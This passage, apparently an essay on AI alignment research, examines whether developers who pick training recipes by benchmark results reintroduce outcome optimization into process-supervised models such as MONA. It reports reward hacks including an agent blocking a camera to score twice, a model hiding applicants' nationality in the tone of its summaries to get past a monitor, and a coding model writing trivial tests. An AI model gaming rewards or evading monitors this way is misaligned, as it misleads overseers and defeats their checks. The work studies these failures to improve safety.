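# Choosing Training Recipes by Benchmark Results: How Much Outcome Pressure It Puts on Process-Supervised AI

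## Training on approved steps, and the developers who choose the method

Process supervision trains an AI system on feedback about whether each of its steps is good, given by an overseer who ignores what the step led to. Outcome supervision trains it on feedback about the final result alone. Some proposals for making AI safe rely on process supervision. The idea is that a system that is never rewarded for its results has no incentive to get good-looking results by bad means. However, the system's developers still look at its results before they finish deciding how to train it.

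A firm could train an AI to write business plans in two ways. It could carry out the plans, wait a year and train the AI on the returns, which makes whatever choices preceded high returns more likely, even if nobody knows why they worked. Or it could have a supervisor read each proposed step before anyone acts on it, such as surveying competitors, leasing the larger warehouse or applying for a loan, and score how sensible the step looks. That score doesn't change if the warehouse later loses money. The two methods differ most when plans succeed for the wrong reasons. For example, loan applications might be approved more often when they leave out an old debt. Training on returns would reinforce the omission whether or not anyone had noticed it. Training on the supervisor's scores would reinforce it only if the supervisor rated such applications higher, and a supervisor who had missed the omission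 would have no particular reason to do that.

### The case for supervising steps

Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant named Elicit, argued for process supervision in a 2022 post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun. One of the post's examples is a literature review by someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would benefit them. They define the question, search for candidate papers, and check whether each study is a randomized trial, has participants similar to them and has a tolerable risk of bias. They exclude the studies that fail and summarize the rest. If none remain, they relax the question and search again. There is no answer key to check the conclusion against, so any trust people have in it comes from trusting the steps. To build an AI that works this way, developers break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own,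 and collect human demonstrations or feedback for each.

Training on approved steps is appealing partly because outcome data are expensive or impossible to gather for some tasks, such as making forecasts that run over decades or answering questions of policy. AI that learns only from outcomes will therefore get good at keeping people watching videos well before it gets good at policy. The other reason is safety. Any measure of outcomes is a stand-in for what people want, and Ought expects that a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to raise the measure by compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution than by doing the work. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, which means scoring highly in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Developers may avoid this problem if they understand the role of every component and build each one based on an argument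 that it will fill that role, because they then don't depend on a measure the system could game. Ought calls this approach "safety by construction".

The phrase is stronger than the post's full claim, which allows for some outcome optimization. Ought also writes that "most systems will likely end up somewhere in between", and gives the example of an AI business adviser. The AI imitates actions that a person would choose in advance, but when several actions look about equally good, it uses predicted long-term metrics to choose among them. Ought thinks "we're likely in good shape" if most systems are largely process-based by the time AI transforms the world, with small amounts of outcome optimization mixed in, but it gives no figure for those amounts.

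Ought did not expect the amounts to stay small by themselves, either. End-to-end training on a single overall metric can almost always improve that metric, and in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way displaced more structured ones. Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system might itself reject changes that raised its scores but made its parts harder to understand. In a comment under Ought's post, Ivan Vendrov asked why the people maintaining such a system would want it to follow that rule, given how strongly they would be tempted to improve the outcome metric.

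Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, emphasizes training an AI to produce plans that look good to humans rather than to accomplish what the plans describe. The AI's reward depends on how the plan reads and never, or hardly ever, on its results. To get reward illegitimately, the AI would have to manipulate a fairly simple event, a person reading a plan and approving it, which offers far fewer opportunities for manipulation than the wider world where someone might carry out the plan.

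Karnofsky's version does not require anyone to understand how the AI arrived at a step. The AI may think for five hours in a way nobody can follow, as long as it has no internet access or contact with people during that time. It then proposes an action, such as sending an email. On a small fraction of occasions, the developers freeze everything before the email goes out, judge how reasonable the proposal looks, and update the model on that judgement. The update applies only to what the AI did since its previous step. The essential condition is that no training signal ever passes through a sequence in which the AI acts in the real world and the consequences play out. So if an AI happens on some minor grab for money or influence and does better at its task because of it, training does not reinforce that behaviour.

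The condition leaves the AI with an incentive to write proposals that look better than they are. It may also create a lot of work for auditors. For example, an AI halfway through designing an aeroplane might propose asking a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. The question might be inspired or pointless, and an auditor who has not followed the project can hardly tell which without redoing much of it. If a developer worries that this kind of approval is producing a useless system, the obvious way to find out is to run the system and see how it does.

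### The MONA objective

A team at Google DeepMind turned the condition into something one can write on a line. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Their starting point is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) so as to collect as much reward as possible. At step $i$, in situation $s_i$, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

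$$r(s_i,\pi(s_i)) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for a step, $T$ is the last step, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the ways things might go. Because of the sum, an action earns credit for every reward it later makes possible, including rewards that nobody meant to offer. MONA drops the sum and adds a term for approval:

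$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{\pi}\big(r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i))+r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big)$$

$r^{I}$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^{A}$ is the approval, an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how useful the step will be. The optimization is myopic because it ignores all later rewards, but the overseer looks as far ahead as they can when judging a step. Any long-range planning this training teaches must therefore come from plans whose purpose the overseer could see.

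Suppose that in the loan example, receiving the money brings a reward of 10 two steps after the application. An honest application succeeds 40% of the time, and one that leaves out the old debt succeeds 90% of the time. With $\gamma$ set to 1 and no other rewards, the expected reward is 4 for the honest application and 9 for the other, so ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the omission. MONA's objective excludes the later reward. If the overseer misses the debt and gives both applications the same approval, say 3, they score equally under MONA, so training doesn't push the policy towards the omission even though the overseer failed to catch it.

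Feedback on each step would not be enough to bring this about. In their main comparison, Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods identical step-by-step rewards and varied only whether later rewards flowed back to earlier steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning picked up multi-step reward hacks and MONA did not. The approval also must not draw on observed consequences of the action. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct it. At the safe end, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and asks whether the step would help. Further along, the overseer relies on professional forecasters, then on simulations. At the far end, the overseer plays the whole episode out in the real environment and computes the approval from the final reward, which makes MONA the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. How far along this range a developer can safely go is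 still an open question. Heath (2026) began to explore it in a toy gridworld in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

MONA still uses some results in training. The reward for a step can measure what that step achieves immediately. In one of the team's tasks, the last step is to write a program, and the reward for that step depends on how many tests the program passes. MONA prevents such a reward from shaping the earlier steps.

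### The loop around the training run

All of this concerns the training loop, the automatic process that updates a model's weights within one run. Before and around any run, developers choose a recipe, which here means the supervision scheme, the prompts, the data mix, other settings, and which checkpoint to keep (a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training). They rarely get the recipe right the first time. In what is called the research loop, they try a recipe, test the resulting model, change something and try again, then keep the best recipe.

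In symbols, let $c$ be a recipe, let $\theta(c)$ be the model that the training loop produces from it, and let $M$ be an outcome metric, a score computed from final results such as answer accuracy or task completion. A research loop that runs on outcomes picks

$$c^{*}=\arg\max_{c}\,M(\theta(c))$$

from among the recipes that the developers have tried. The training loop inside $\theta(c)$ may run on approval alone, with $M$ nowhere in its objective. The metric comes in one level up.

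Ought's definitions already put this sort of choice on the outcome side. Along with reinforcement learning, its examples of outcome supervision include neural architecture search, in which a program selects network designs and settings for their low validation loss (few errors on data kept out of training). It is hard to see why the classification should change when a person does the selecting. The MONA experiments also involved some selection by results. Farquhar and colleagues report that they picked their training settings "so that both methods work" and did not tune them to any specific quantity. That is about as little outcome pressure as such a choice can apply, though someone still had to check whether the methods worked.

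AI systems now run their own research loops, and the people who build them have had to make the structure explicit. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes AI agents that propose a change to a training recipe, edit the code, launch the run, read the measured outcome and use it to revise their next proposal, with no human inside the search. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes the same nesting, but selects among research agents instead of trained models. An inner loop works on the tasks, while an outer loop rewrites the inner agent's code and accepts or rejects each rewrite by a fixed rule. The outer loop uses a separate score from the one the inner agent works with, so that the inner agent can't directly optimize the criterion used to decide whether to keep it. A model trained on approval is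 in a similar position with its developers' benchmarks, because it doesn't optimize them directly but they still exert selection pressure on it.

Developers can use an outcome metric to choose each of the four parts of the recipe that matter most here. The most striking case is the supervision scheme itself. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, from 2023, compared feedback on each step with feedback on final answers, using a set of mathematics problems. It recommended process supervision partly because it performed significantly better "even when judged by outcomes". This was welcome news for people who favoured process supervision as the safer method, but a developer who adopts it for this reason is choosing it for its results, and would presumably have reconsidered if the comparison had gone the other way.

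This cycle is shorter with prompts, and developers repeat it more often. Yan's *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* advises product teams to start with a simple prompt, measure the results, and rerun the evaluations after every change to see, for example, whether a shorter prompt has made the answers more faithful. Many of these measures, though not all, are outcome metrics. In a process-supervised system, the overseer may be an AI whose prompt describes what a good step looks like. Developers could write ten versions of that prompt, train a model under each, and keep the version whose model completes the most tasks. Each of the ten overseers would still have judged steps in advance, as MONA requires.

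The data mix determines what a model practises on. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports an automated campaign to improve a 30-billion-parameter model after its initial training, in which every candidate started from the same human-written baseline. The system tracked scores on an internal development set and an external leaderboard. In one round it raised the development score to 0.93, largely by fitting a weak category of equation problems, but the leaderboard score did not rise above 0.85. It then rebalanced the subject domains and reweighted its checkpoint selection, ending the round at 0.89 on the development set and 0.86 on the leaderboard. The system used scores to choose the next model's training data, and a developer could use them in the same way to divide a set of approval-rated steps among subjects.

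Developers can also use benchmark scores to choose a checkpoint, and sometimes to decide whether to keep any of the training. *CoEvoBench* (2026) compares AI models acting as researchers. Each can train a base model or revise the harness (the software around it) before submitting a system for testing. One of the weaker researchers, Qwen3.8-max, often chose its submission by scores on the tasks it could see, and used those scores to break a tie between two checkpoints on the set reserved for selection. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, made a single comparison on one benchmark, found that training had lowered the score, and submitted the untrained base model in its harness.

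Developers don't have to choose by benchmark results. They could keep the checkpoint with the highest average approval, or the cheapest one. But they would then have no independent sign of whether the approvals were any good, which is a real loss given how hard an auditor's job can be.

Suppose the firm in the loan application example trains two models on approval alone, using slightly different recipes, and the supervisor approves of both equally. One model has drifted into leaving old debts out of applications, for reasons unrelated to its training objective, and more of its plans get funded. The firm sees the funding rate and keeps that model's recipe. No update in either run rewarded the omission. Is the model still free of outcome optimization if the firm chose the recipe for its outcomes?

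## The argument that choosing by results restores outcome optimization

In one sense the firm's model is free of outcome optimization, because getting a loan never changed its weights. But if banks had funded more of the other model's plans, the firm would have kept that model instead, and the omitted debts are part of the reason they didn't. Someone who thinks this undermines the case for process supervision can put the worry as an argument with four premises:

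1. The safety case needs a model's behaviour to be independent of results that the overseer did not foresee.
2. Developers who keep recipes for their results break that independence.
3. The dependence this creates is strong enough to matter.
4. The dependence favours behaviour that the overseer would reject on understanding it.

If all four premises hold, choosing recipes by results restores some of the outcome optimization that process supervision removed. A developer could accept only the first two, believing that the dependence is too weak to worry about or that it mostly favours good work.

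### Three labs with one approval rule

Three hypothetical labs each build the business planner from the loan example. All three train on MONA's objective and use the same approval rule, under which only an overseer's advance scores change the model. The overseer is an AI that follows written instructions about what a good step looks like. The labs differ in how they choose those instructions.

The first lab writes one training recipe, debates every line until its staff are satisfied, and trains one model on it. The second lab has 100 versions of the recipe, picks one at random, and trains one model on it. The third lab trains a model on each of the same 100 versions, lets every model run a small business for a year, and releases the one that earned the most money.

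Suppose version 37 includes a line favoring concise applications. An overseer following it gives slightly higher scores to loan applications that leave out an old debt, because they are shorter, and nobody has noticed. The second lab ships the resulting model one time in a hundred. The third ships it whenever the extra loans put it ahead of the other 99. That could happen nearly always or hardly more often than by chance, depending on how much the omission earns compared with the other differences between versions. The first lab's staff may argue badly and write the same line. But the money it would bring in did not influence their decision to write it, unless they learned what good instructions look like from last year's most profitable planner.

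Now suppose the second and third labs both ship version 37, trained with the same random seed. The two models are identical down to the last weight, and no inspection of either could reveal which lab it came from. The difference lies in how often a lab that works this way ships such a model, and so in what a customer should expect before looking. Let $u$ stand for a model that profits from something the overseer did not foresee. By Bayes' rule,

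$$P(u\mid \text{kept}) = P(u)\cdot\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid u)}{P(\text{kept})}$$

For the lab that draws from a hat, the fraction is 1, so its shipped models have hidden behaviour at the same rate as its versions. For the lab that keeps the top earner, $P(\text{kept})$ is 1/100 and the fraction can be anywhere from 0 to 100. If a model with the hidden behaviour has a 5% chance of being the top earner, the fraction is 5, so if 2% of versions have the behaviour, 10% of shipped models will have it.

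### What the safety case needs

In a post about the MONA paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say they want agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict, without assuming that humans can notice bad behaviour. Without that assumption, the aim is harder to meet. If overseers could reliably catch bad plans, it wouldn't matter how a model came by them. MONA is for overseers who can't, and it protects them by ensuring that training doesn't reward a plan for consequences nobody predicted. This is very close to the first premise.

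Defenders of process supervision don't claim that it makes training fully independent of outcomes. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, separates two ways in which training could go wrong. In the first, training might reinforce the small grabs for money or influence that worried Karnofsky, and the AI would then make bolder and more skilful ones until nobody could control it. In the second, an AI that behaved perfectly throughout training might later turn on its developers to pursue a long-term goal it had picked up during training. Byrnes thinks process supervision solves the first problem and does little for the second.

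Process supervision solves the problem of escalation, in which each success leads to bolder behavior. The third lab's choice at the end of the year has no such feedback, because version 37's omissions did not grow bolder when they proved profitable. If the lab then wrote 100 variations on version 37, ran them for another year and chose by results again, escalation could return, at one round a year. So a single choice by results threatens the safety case much less than repeated choices do.

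Farquhar and colleagues also treat dependence on results as something a developer can adjust. They tested versions between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning that count rewards only up to a horizon of a few steps ahead. The test took place in Camera Dropbox, a toy world on a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can push both boxes in and score twice. The longer the horizon, the more often the agent learned to block the camera. When the team added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the hack. In a variant where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the team could lengthen the horizon further before the hack appeared.

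At least in this toy world, then, some influence from later results did no harm, as long as it was too weak to find the available hacks. I think the first premise is right about which kind of dependence is dangerous but too strict about how much is acceptable.

### An incentive inside the run and a filter outside it

MONA's central theorem appears to contradict the second premise. Farquhar and colleagues state it using a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision, and utility nodes represent what the agent tries to maximize with that decision. An agent has a control incentive on a node $X$ if it could score higher by controlling $X$ directly. The diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

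When it takes action $a_i$, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on every state $s_i,\dots,s_T$ and every reward $r_i,\dots,r_T$. A MONA agent has one on $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, and on nothing later. The proof is short. For ordinary reinforcement learning, the chain

$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\cdots\to s_j\to r_j$$

ends at a utility node for every later step $j$. Under MONA, later rewards are not utility nodes for the current action and no arrows lead from them to one, so nothing after the current step qualifies. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of its action, but none to set up a hack that pays off later.

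The theorem holds in all 100 of the third lab's runs. The year's earnings are never used in a training update, so they add no arrow from any action to anything that action aims to maximize, and choosing a run's model afterwards cannot change what happened in that run. But the same test can be applied to the lab, with its choice of instructions as the decision and the year's earnings as the utility node. A chain of arrows runs from the instructions to the approvals, the trained model, its loan applications, the banks' decisions and the earnings. The lab has a control incentive on everything along that chain, including the later consequences that MONA removed from the agent's incentives. The theorem and the second premise are compatible because they concern different decision-makers.

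One way to tell an incentive from a filter is to ask what would happen if the world changed during a run. If banks began checking for old debts halfway through training, a model in ordinary reinforcement learning would stop omitting them, because the omission would no longer be rewarded. The model trained on version 37 would come out the same, and only the lab's choice at the end of the year would change. A filter also can select a behaviour only after it appears, whereas training can build one gradually.

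Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent could stumble on a multi-step hack if the steps that set it up happen to score well in the short term. They consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search, because plans that look good but are bad are hard to find by accident. This seems right for a single run. The third lab, however, conducts a small deliberate search over such accidents when it compares 100 runs and keeps the one that scored best.

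In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrate experimentally that an outer loop can have this effect. They call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed when the learner would come to act on it given enough training. They had simple agents play a prisoner's dilemma against their own past selves. An agent that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained one point on the next step. The learning rule counted only the current step's reward, so the agents should have learned to defect, and they almost always did.

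The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes the learners' settings. The rewards and the short-sighted learning rule did not change, but now many agents cooperated. An agent that had been cooperating tended to score well because of its own earlier choices, so the outer loop copied it. The effect required large populations and frequent copying. When the researchers rotated the agents among different copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to another agent, cooperation fell to nearly its original level.

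Krueger and colleagues found something similar in a simulated news service, where a program learned to predict which articles users would click. Adding an outer loop that only copied the more accurate of 20 learners made predictions improve faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users shift faster. Users who have changed to suit a program are easier to predict. For a given level of accuracy, the outer loop caused more shift above 60% accuracy and less below it, so only fairly strong learners seem to have improved their predictions by changing users.

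This is good evidence that selection can undo the short-sightedness of a learning rule. It is weaker evidence about choosing recipes, because population-based training copies weights directly, many times within a run. Someone who picks among overseer instructions affects the weights only indirectly, and perhaps only once. Choosing a checkpoint is closer to population-based training, and a developer who repeatedly keeps the best-scoring checkpoint and resumes training from it is doing much the same thing by hand.

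### Six ways to build approval

The second premise also raises the question of how far a lab has moved towards ordinary reinforcement learning when it chooses its overseer by results. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of approvals with six points, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | What can slip in |
|---|---|
| 1. Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and asks whether the step helps | Very little, but the agent can only help with plans the overseer could carry out |
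| 2. Predicts how useful the step is, assuming the agent carries on | Little, since the overseer must see why the step helps |
| 3. Hands the prediction to a research team or a prediction market | Hacks that the predictors foresee and don't mention |
| 4. Finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment, and uses the reward | Hacks that the overseer completes without realizing it |
| 5. Has the agent finish the task in a simulator, and uses the consequences | Any hack that works in the simulator |
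| 6. Plays out the whole episode in the real environment, and uses the final reward | Everything, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second way to be the right one in many cases, and used it in their main experiments. The third lab also uses it for individual approvals, because each of its 100 overseers judges a step by prediction alone. But the lab chose among those overseers using real consequences over a full year, the kind of information that enters at the bottom of the table. It used only one figure for each finished model, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would use the rewards from every episode.

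Trying more versions would bring the lab closer to outcome optimization. Any behaviour can be trained by a rule that approves exactly the actions involved, so a lab that could try every possible approval rule and keep the one that scored highest would end up with the highest-scoring behaviour, including any hacks. Farquhar and colleagues prove a related result. If approval equals the reward that a perfect policy would go on to collect, MONA's objective yields a policy that is optimal over the whole episode. This proves, as they intend, that MONA can produce capable agents, but when the measured reward contains a hack, the optimal policy uses it. A lab that searches for the approval rule with the best measured results is searching for that policy, even if 100 tries cover a negligible share of the possible rules.

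The same team tested what happens when results directly affect approval. Acting as the lender, the model first summarized a loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

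The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, which let it exceed that ceiling without triggering the monitor. For example, it wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh applicant and a doubtful one for an English applicant with identical finances. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and its decisions did not change when the researchers altered only the nationality.

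The researchers then changed only the source of approval. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which was not updated during training, and used the reward from its loan decision as approval. Training was still myopic, so the model being trained had no incentive to coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to coordinate with the frozen model instead. It encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, the frozen model responded to the tone, and the hack returned. This is a failure of the fourth way in the table, and it shows that myopic training offers little protection when approval itself comes from results.

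The experiment is only an analogue of the third lab's situation. In the experiment, the result of the frozen model's decision entered every update, so training could adjust the tone of summaries case by case. The third lab chooses among finished models, so the results it selects on can't guide such adjustments during training. If none of its 100 versions happened to produce the trick, the lab could not select a version that did.

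Heath has tried several kinds of approval in Camera Dropbox. In the original team's reference data, hacking occurred in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and in none under MONA with ideal approval, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the ideal approval with a score from two learned classifiers, calculated by subtracting the prediction of hacking from the prediction of intended behaviour. The best such run had no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. This is weak evidence about safety, because these were pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, and most of the agents failed at the task. A developer who saw the 11.9% would naturally try other classifiers until the number rose, and would then be choosing approval by its results.

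### Whether results favour what the overseer would reject

A business can earn more because its planner hides debts or because its planner is good. The fourth premise therefore depends partly on whether approval and results diverge in dangerous ways. Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who later became the MONA paper's senior author, debated this question in 2020.

Ngo argued that myopic training gives up a great deal for no clear safety benefit. To train a capable agent, the supervisor must score each action by how useful it will be later, so any approval worth having already tracks predicted outcomes. Ngo also pointed out that every approval function $A(s,a)$ has an equivalent in ordinary reinforcement learning. If an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ and arrives in $s'$, give it the reward

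$$R(s,a,s')=A(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}A(s',a')$$

The subtracted term cancels the best approval available at the next step, so an agent that adds up all its future rewards ranks actions in exactly the order of their approval. The same ways of thinking, including long-term planning, would therefore succeed under either kind of training.

Ngo also did not think that approval in advance would prevent manipulation. Suppose a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to work propaganda into it. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the novel, is persuaded by the propaganda in that prediction, and gives the paragraph a higher score. If the supervisor's predictions were too vague to convey the propaganda, they would also be too vague for judging which bolts a rocket will need months later.

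Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking, and that perfect approval could be converted into perfect rewards, but thought the two methods differ when feedback is slightly wrong. Shah argued that small errors in a reward can make a catastrophe the best available strategy, because money and power help with almost any goal, while small errors in approval rarely do, because the supervisor would have to approve of the steps towards the catastrophe. Shah's example was a boat-racing program that drove in circles to collect points, which a human scoring each action would not have approved of. Ngo replied that a human who could spot the problem could penalize it through rewards just as well. By the end, they broadly agreed that they differed on whether people can judge actions except by estimating their consequences, especially if the overseer is more capable than the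 agent.

Alex Turner added that many separate approvals would have to fit together to produce a dangerous policy. Ngo answered that the approvals aren't really separate, since the supervisor judges all of them by the same expected outcome.

The third lab complicates Shah's and Turner's position. Their reassurance applies to typical errors, which occur regardless of what they earn. A lab that keeps the top earner out of 100 versions favours the one with the most profitable combination of errors, so those errors are no longer typical. But all 100 overseers would presumably refuse a step that was plainly a grab for power, and choosing among them cannot favour a behaviour they all refuse. The risk comes from behaviours that some overseers miss, such as the one involving the old debt.

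If Ngo is right, the fourth premise is somewhat weaker, since real earnings would mostly correct an overseer's predictions about earnings. But the independence that process supervision was supposed to provide would also have been less valuable from the start.

A result from Farquhar and colleagues bears directly on this argument, although they did not collect it for that purpose. In their programming task, the model first wrote ten tests and then wrote a program that had to pass them. A rater checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to repeat one trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. This model scored higher than the MONA model on the measured reward but lower on a separate set of thorough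 tests. A developer choosing between the two by measured reward would therefore have kept the model that had learned the hack, while one using the thorough tests would have rejected it.

Both scores are outcome metrics, so whether results favour the hack depends on whether it raises the score the developer looks at. A thorough test helps, but somebody has to think of what to test, and the safety case is meant to cover problems nobody has thought of.

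Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition for process and outcome supervision to agree. After any history $h$ of actions and observations, let $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{proc}}(h)$ be the actions that do best by the process reward, and $\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{out}}(h)$ those that do best by the final outcome. Every behaviour that is optimal for the process reward is also optimal for the outcome if and only if

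$$\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{proc}}(h)\subseteq\mathcal{A}^*_{\text{out}}(h)\quad\text{for every history }h$$

The researchers tested this on small models that had to guess a hidden answer and could first give up some reward for clues. Models trained on final outcomes behaved most like a perfect planner, while models trained on the immediate value of each step behaved most like a rule that looks one clue ahead. The researchers then credited each step with a growing fraction of the progress made later. The models switched to planning when that fraction was between 0.5 and 0.7, and violations of the condition disappeared between 0.90 and 0.95. The contrast between planning and looking one clue ahead also appeared in a small language model given plain-English descriptions of its tools.

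When the condition holds, a model that is already optimal for the process reward can't achieve better outcomes, so developers who choose by results have a reason to prefer a different behaviour only when the condition fails. In this task, a lab that set the credit fraction by final scores would presumably have raised it to about 0.95, restoring most of the later credit that MONA removes. That would have been an improvement here, because the final score measured exactly what the researchers wanted. But in the loan experiment, the best decisions by the final score used nationality, and the whole reason for using MONA was that process and outcome disagreed.

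The fourth premise therefore holds only if the outcome metric rewards something overseers would reject and at least some of them fail to see it. Even then, choosing by results also favours better planning and luck.

### How strong the dependence is

The third premise is about quantity. In the example of the labs, the strength of the dependence is the fraction $P(\text{kept}\mid u)/P(\text{kept})$. Neither MONA's theorem nor the debate between Ngo and Shah determines its value, which depends on how many versions the lab compares and how much the hidden behaviour adds to earnings relative to the other differences between models.

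The recipes must also produce different behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Byrnes expects that when several possible motivations fit the same history of rewards, a learning system tends to keep whichever it finds first. If so, runs with equally good approval could end with quite different aims, giving a choice by results plenty of variation to select from. However, Byrnes is assuming future systems that learn somewhat as human brains do. In one of the loan experiments, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The results hardly changed, so a lab would have had little basis for choosing between the two recipes. The model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, and the researchers think that tendency outweighed the mistake.

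## How much selection a choice among recipes exerts

When a lab keeps one of $N$ versions, the choice multiplies the rate of a hidden behaviour $u$ by $P(\text{kept}\mid u)/P(\text{kept})$, which is at most $N$. The number of bits of selection is the base-2 logarithm of this maximum, $\log_2 N$. This is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the kept version, and it grows by one each time $N$ doubles. Keeping one of 128 recipes is therefore 7 bits of selection.

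The effect of choosing among 128 recipes, which is 7 bits of selection, depends on how common the behaviour was to begin with. If one recipe in a million produces it, the lab will ship it at most 128 times in a million, however profitable it is. If each recipe has an independent 2% chance of producing it, the chance that at least one of the 128 does so is $1-0.98^{128}$, or about 92%. The lab will then ship the behaviour about 92% of the time if it is profitable enough.

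### The best of N

The ceiling describes the worst case. We can estimate how far a typical choice shifts what a lab ships by using research on best-of-$N$, the practice of drawing $N$ candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Developers mostly use it on a language model's answers to a single prompt, but the mathematics doesn't depend on what the candidates are.

Suppose the developers draw each recipe independently from a large pool of recipes they might have written. Give each one a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the pool that it outscores. Before selection, all ranks are equally likely. The best of $N$ ranks falls below $u$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $u^N$, so the winner's rank has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The usual measure of the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages, over what the lab would keep, the logarithm of how many times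 likelier selection made it:

$$D=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\,\ln\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N=128$ this is $4.85-0.99$, or about 3.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which is about 5.6 bits. This is lower than 7 bits because only a recipe at the very top of the pool becomes 128 times likelier, and most winners fall slightly short of the top.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It can be far too high when candidates repeat one another. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Drawing more candidates makes the better output nearly certain, but the divergence can never exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. If no single output has a probability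 above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. Likewise, if 128 versions of an overseer's prompt yield only two kinds of model, in equal numbers, choosing among them can shift the outcome by at most one bit.

Neither figure shows how much better the winner is. For that one has to assume something about the scores, and the simplest assumption is that they follow a normal distribution. Measured in standard deviations above the average, the expected score of the winner is

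$$m_N=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a score below $x$. The integral has no simple general solution, but a computer can evaluate it easily.

| Recipes compared | Bits of selection | Divergence bound (nats) | Winner's expected lead (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
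| 15 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 32 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 128 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 12.8 | 4.9 |

The lead grows slowly. A developer who went from 128 recipes to a million would not even double it.

The same assumption gives a value for the fraction in the example of the labs. Suppose only one of the 128 models has a hidden behaviour that raises its expected score. If the behaviour adds a tenth of a standard deviation, the model becomes about 1.3 times as likely to win. If it adds one standard deviation, the model becomes about 9 times as likely to win, and its chance rises from 0.8% to 7%. If it adds two, the model becomes about 38 times as likely to win, with a 29% chance. The choice therefore only slightly favours a behaviour that adds little to the score, because other differences between recipes also affect their scores.

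### Luck in the winning score

Some of those other reasons are luck. A model's score depends on which questions the test happens to contain, and on the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training data. Selection favours lucky recipes as well as good ones, so the winner's score overstates its quality. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize.

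Let $r$ be the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between recipes. If quality and luck are independent and both normal, the best estimate of a recipe's true lead is $r$ times its observed lead. With $N=128$ and $r=0.5$, the winner scores 2.6 standard deviations above average, of which 1.3 are real. The true qualities are also less spread out than the scores, with a standard deviation $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, times as large. Dividing 1.3 by 0.71 puts the winner about 1.8 true standard deviations above average. In general the true lead is

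$$\sqrt{r}\;m_N$$

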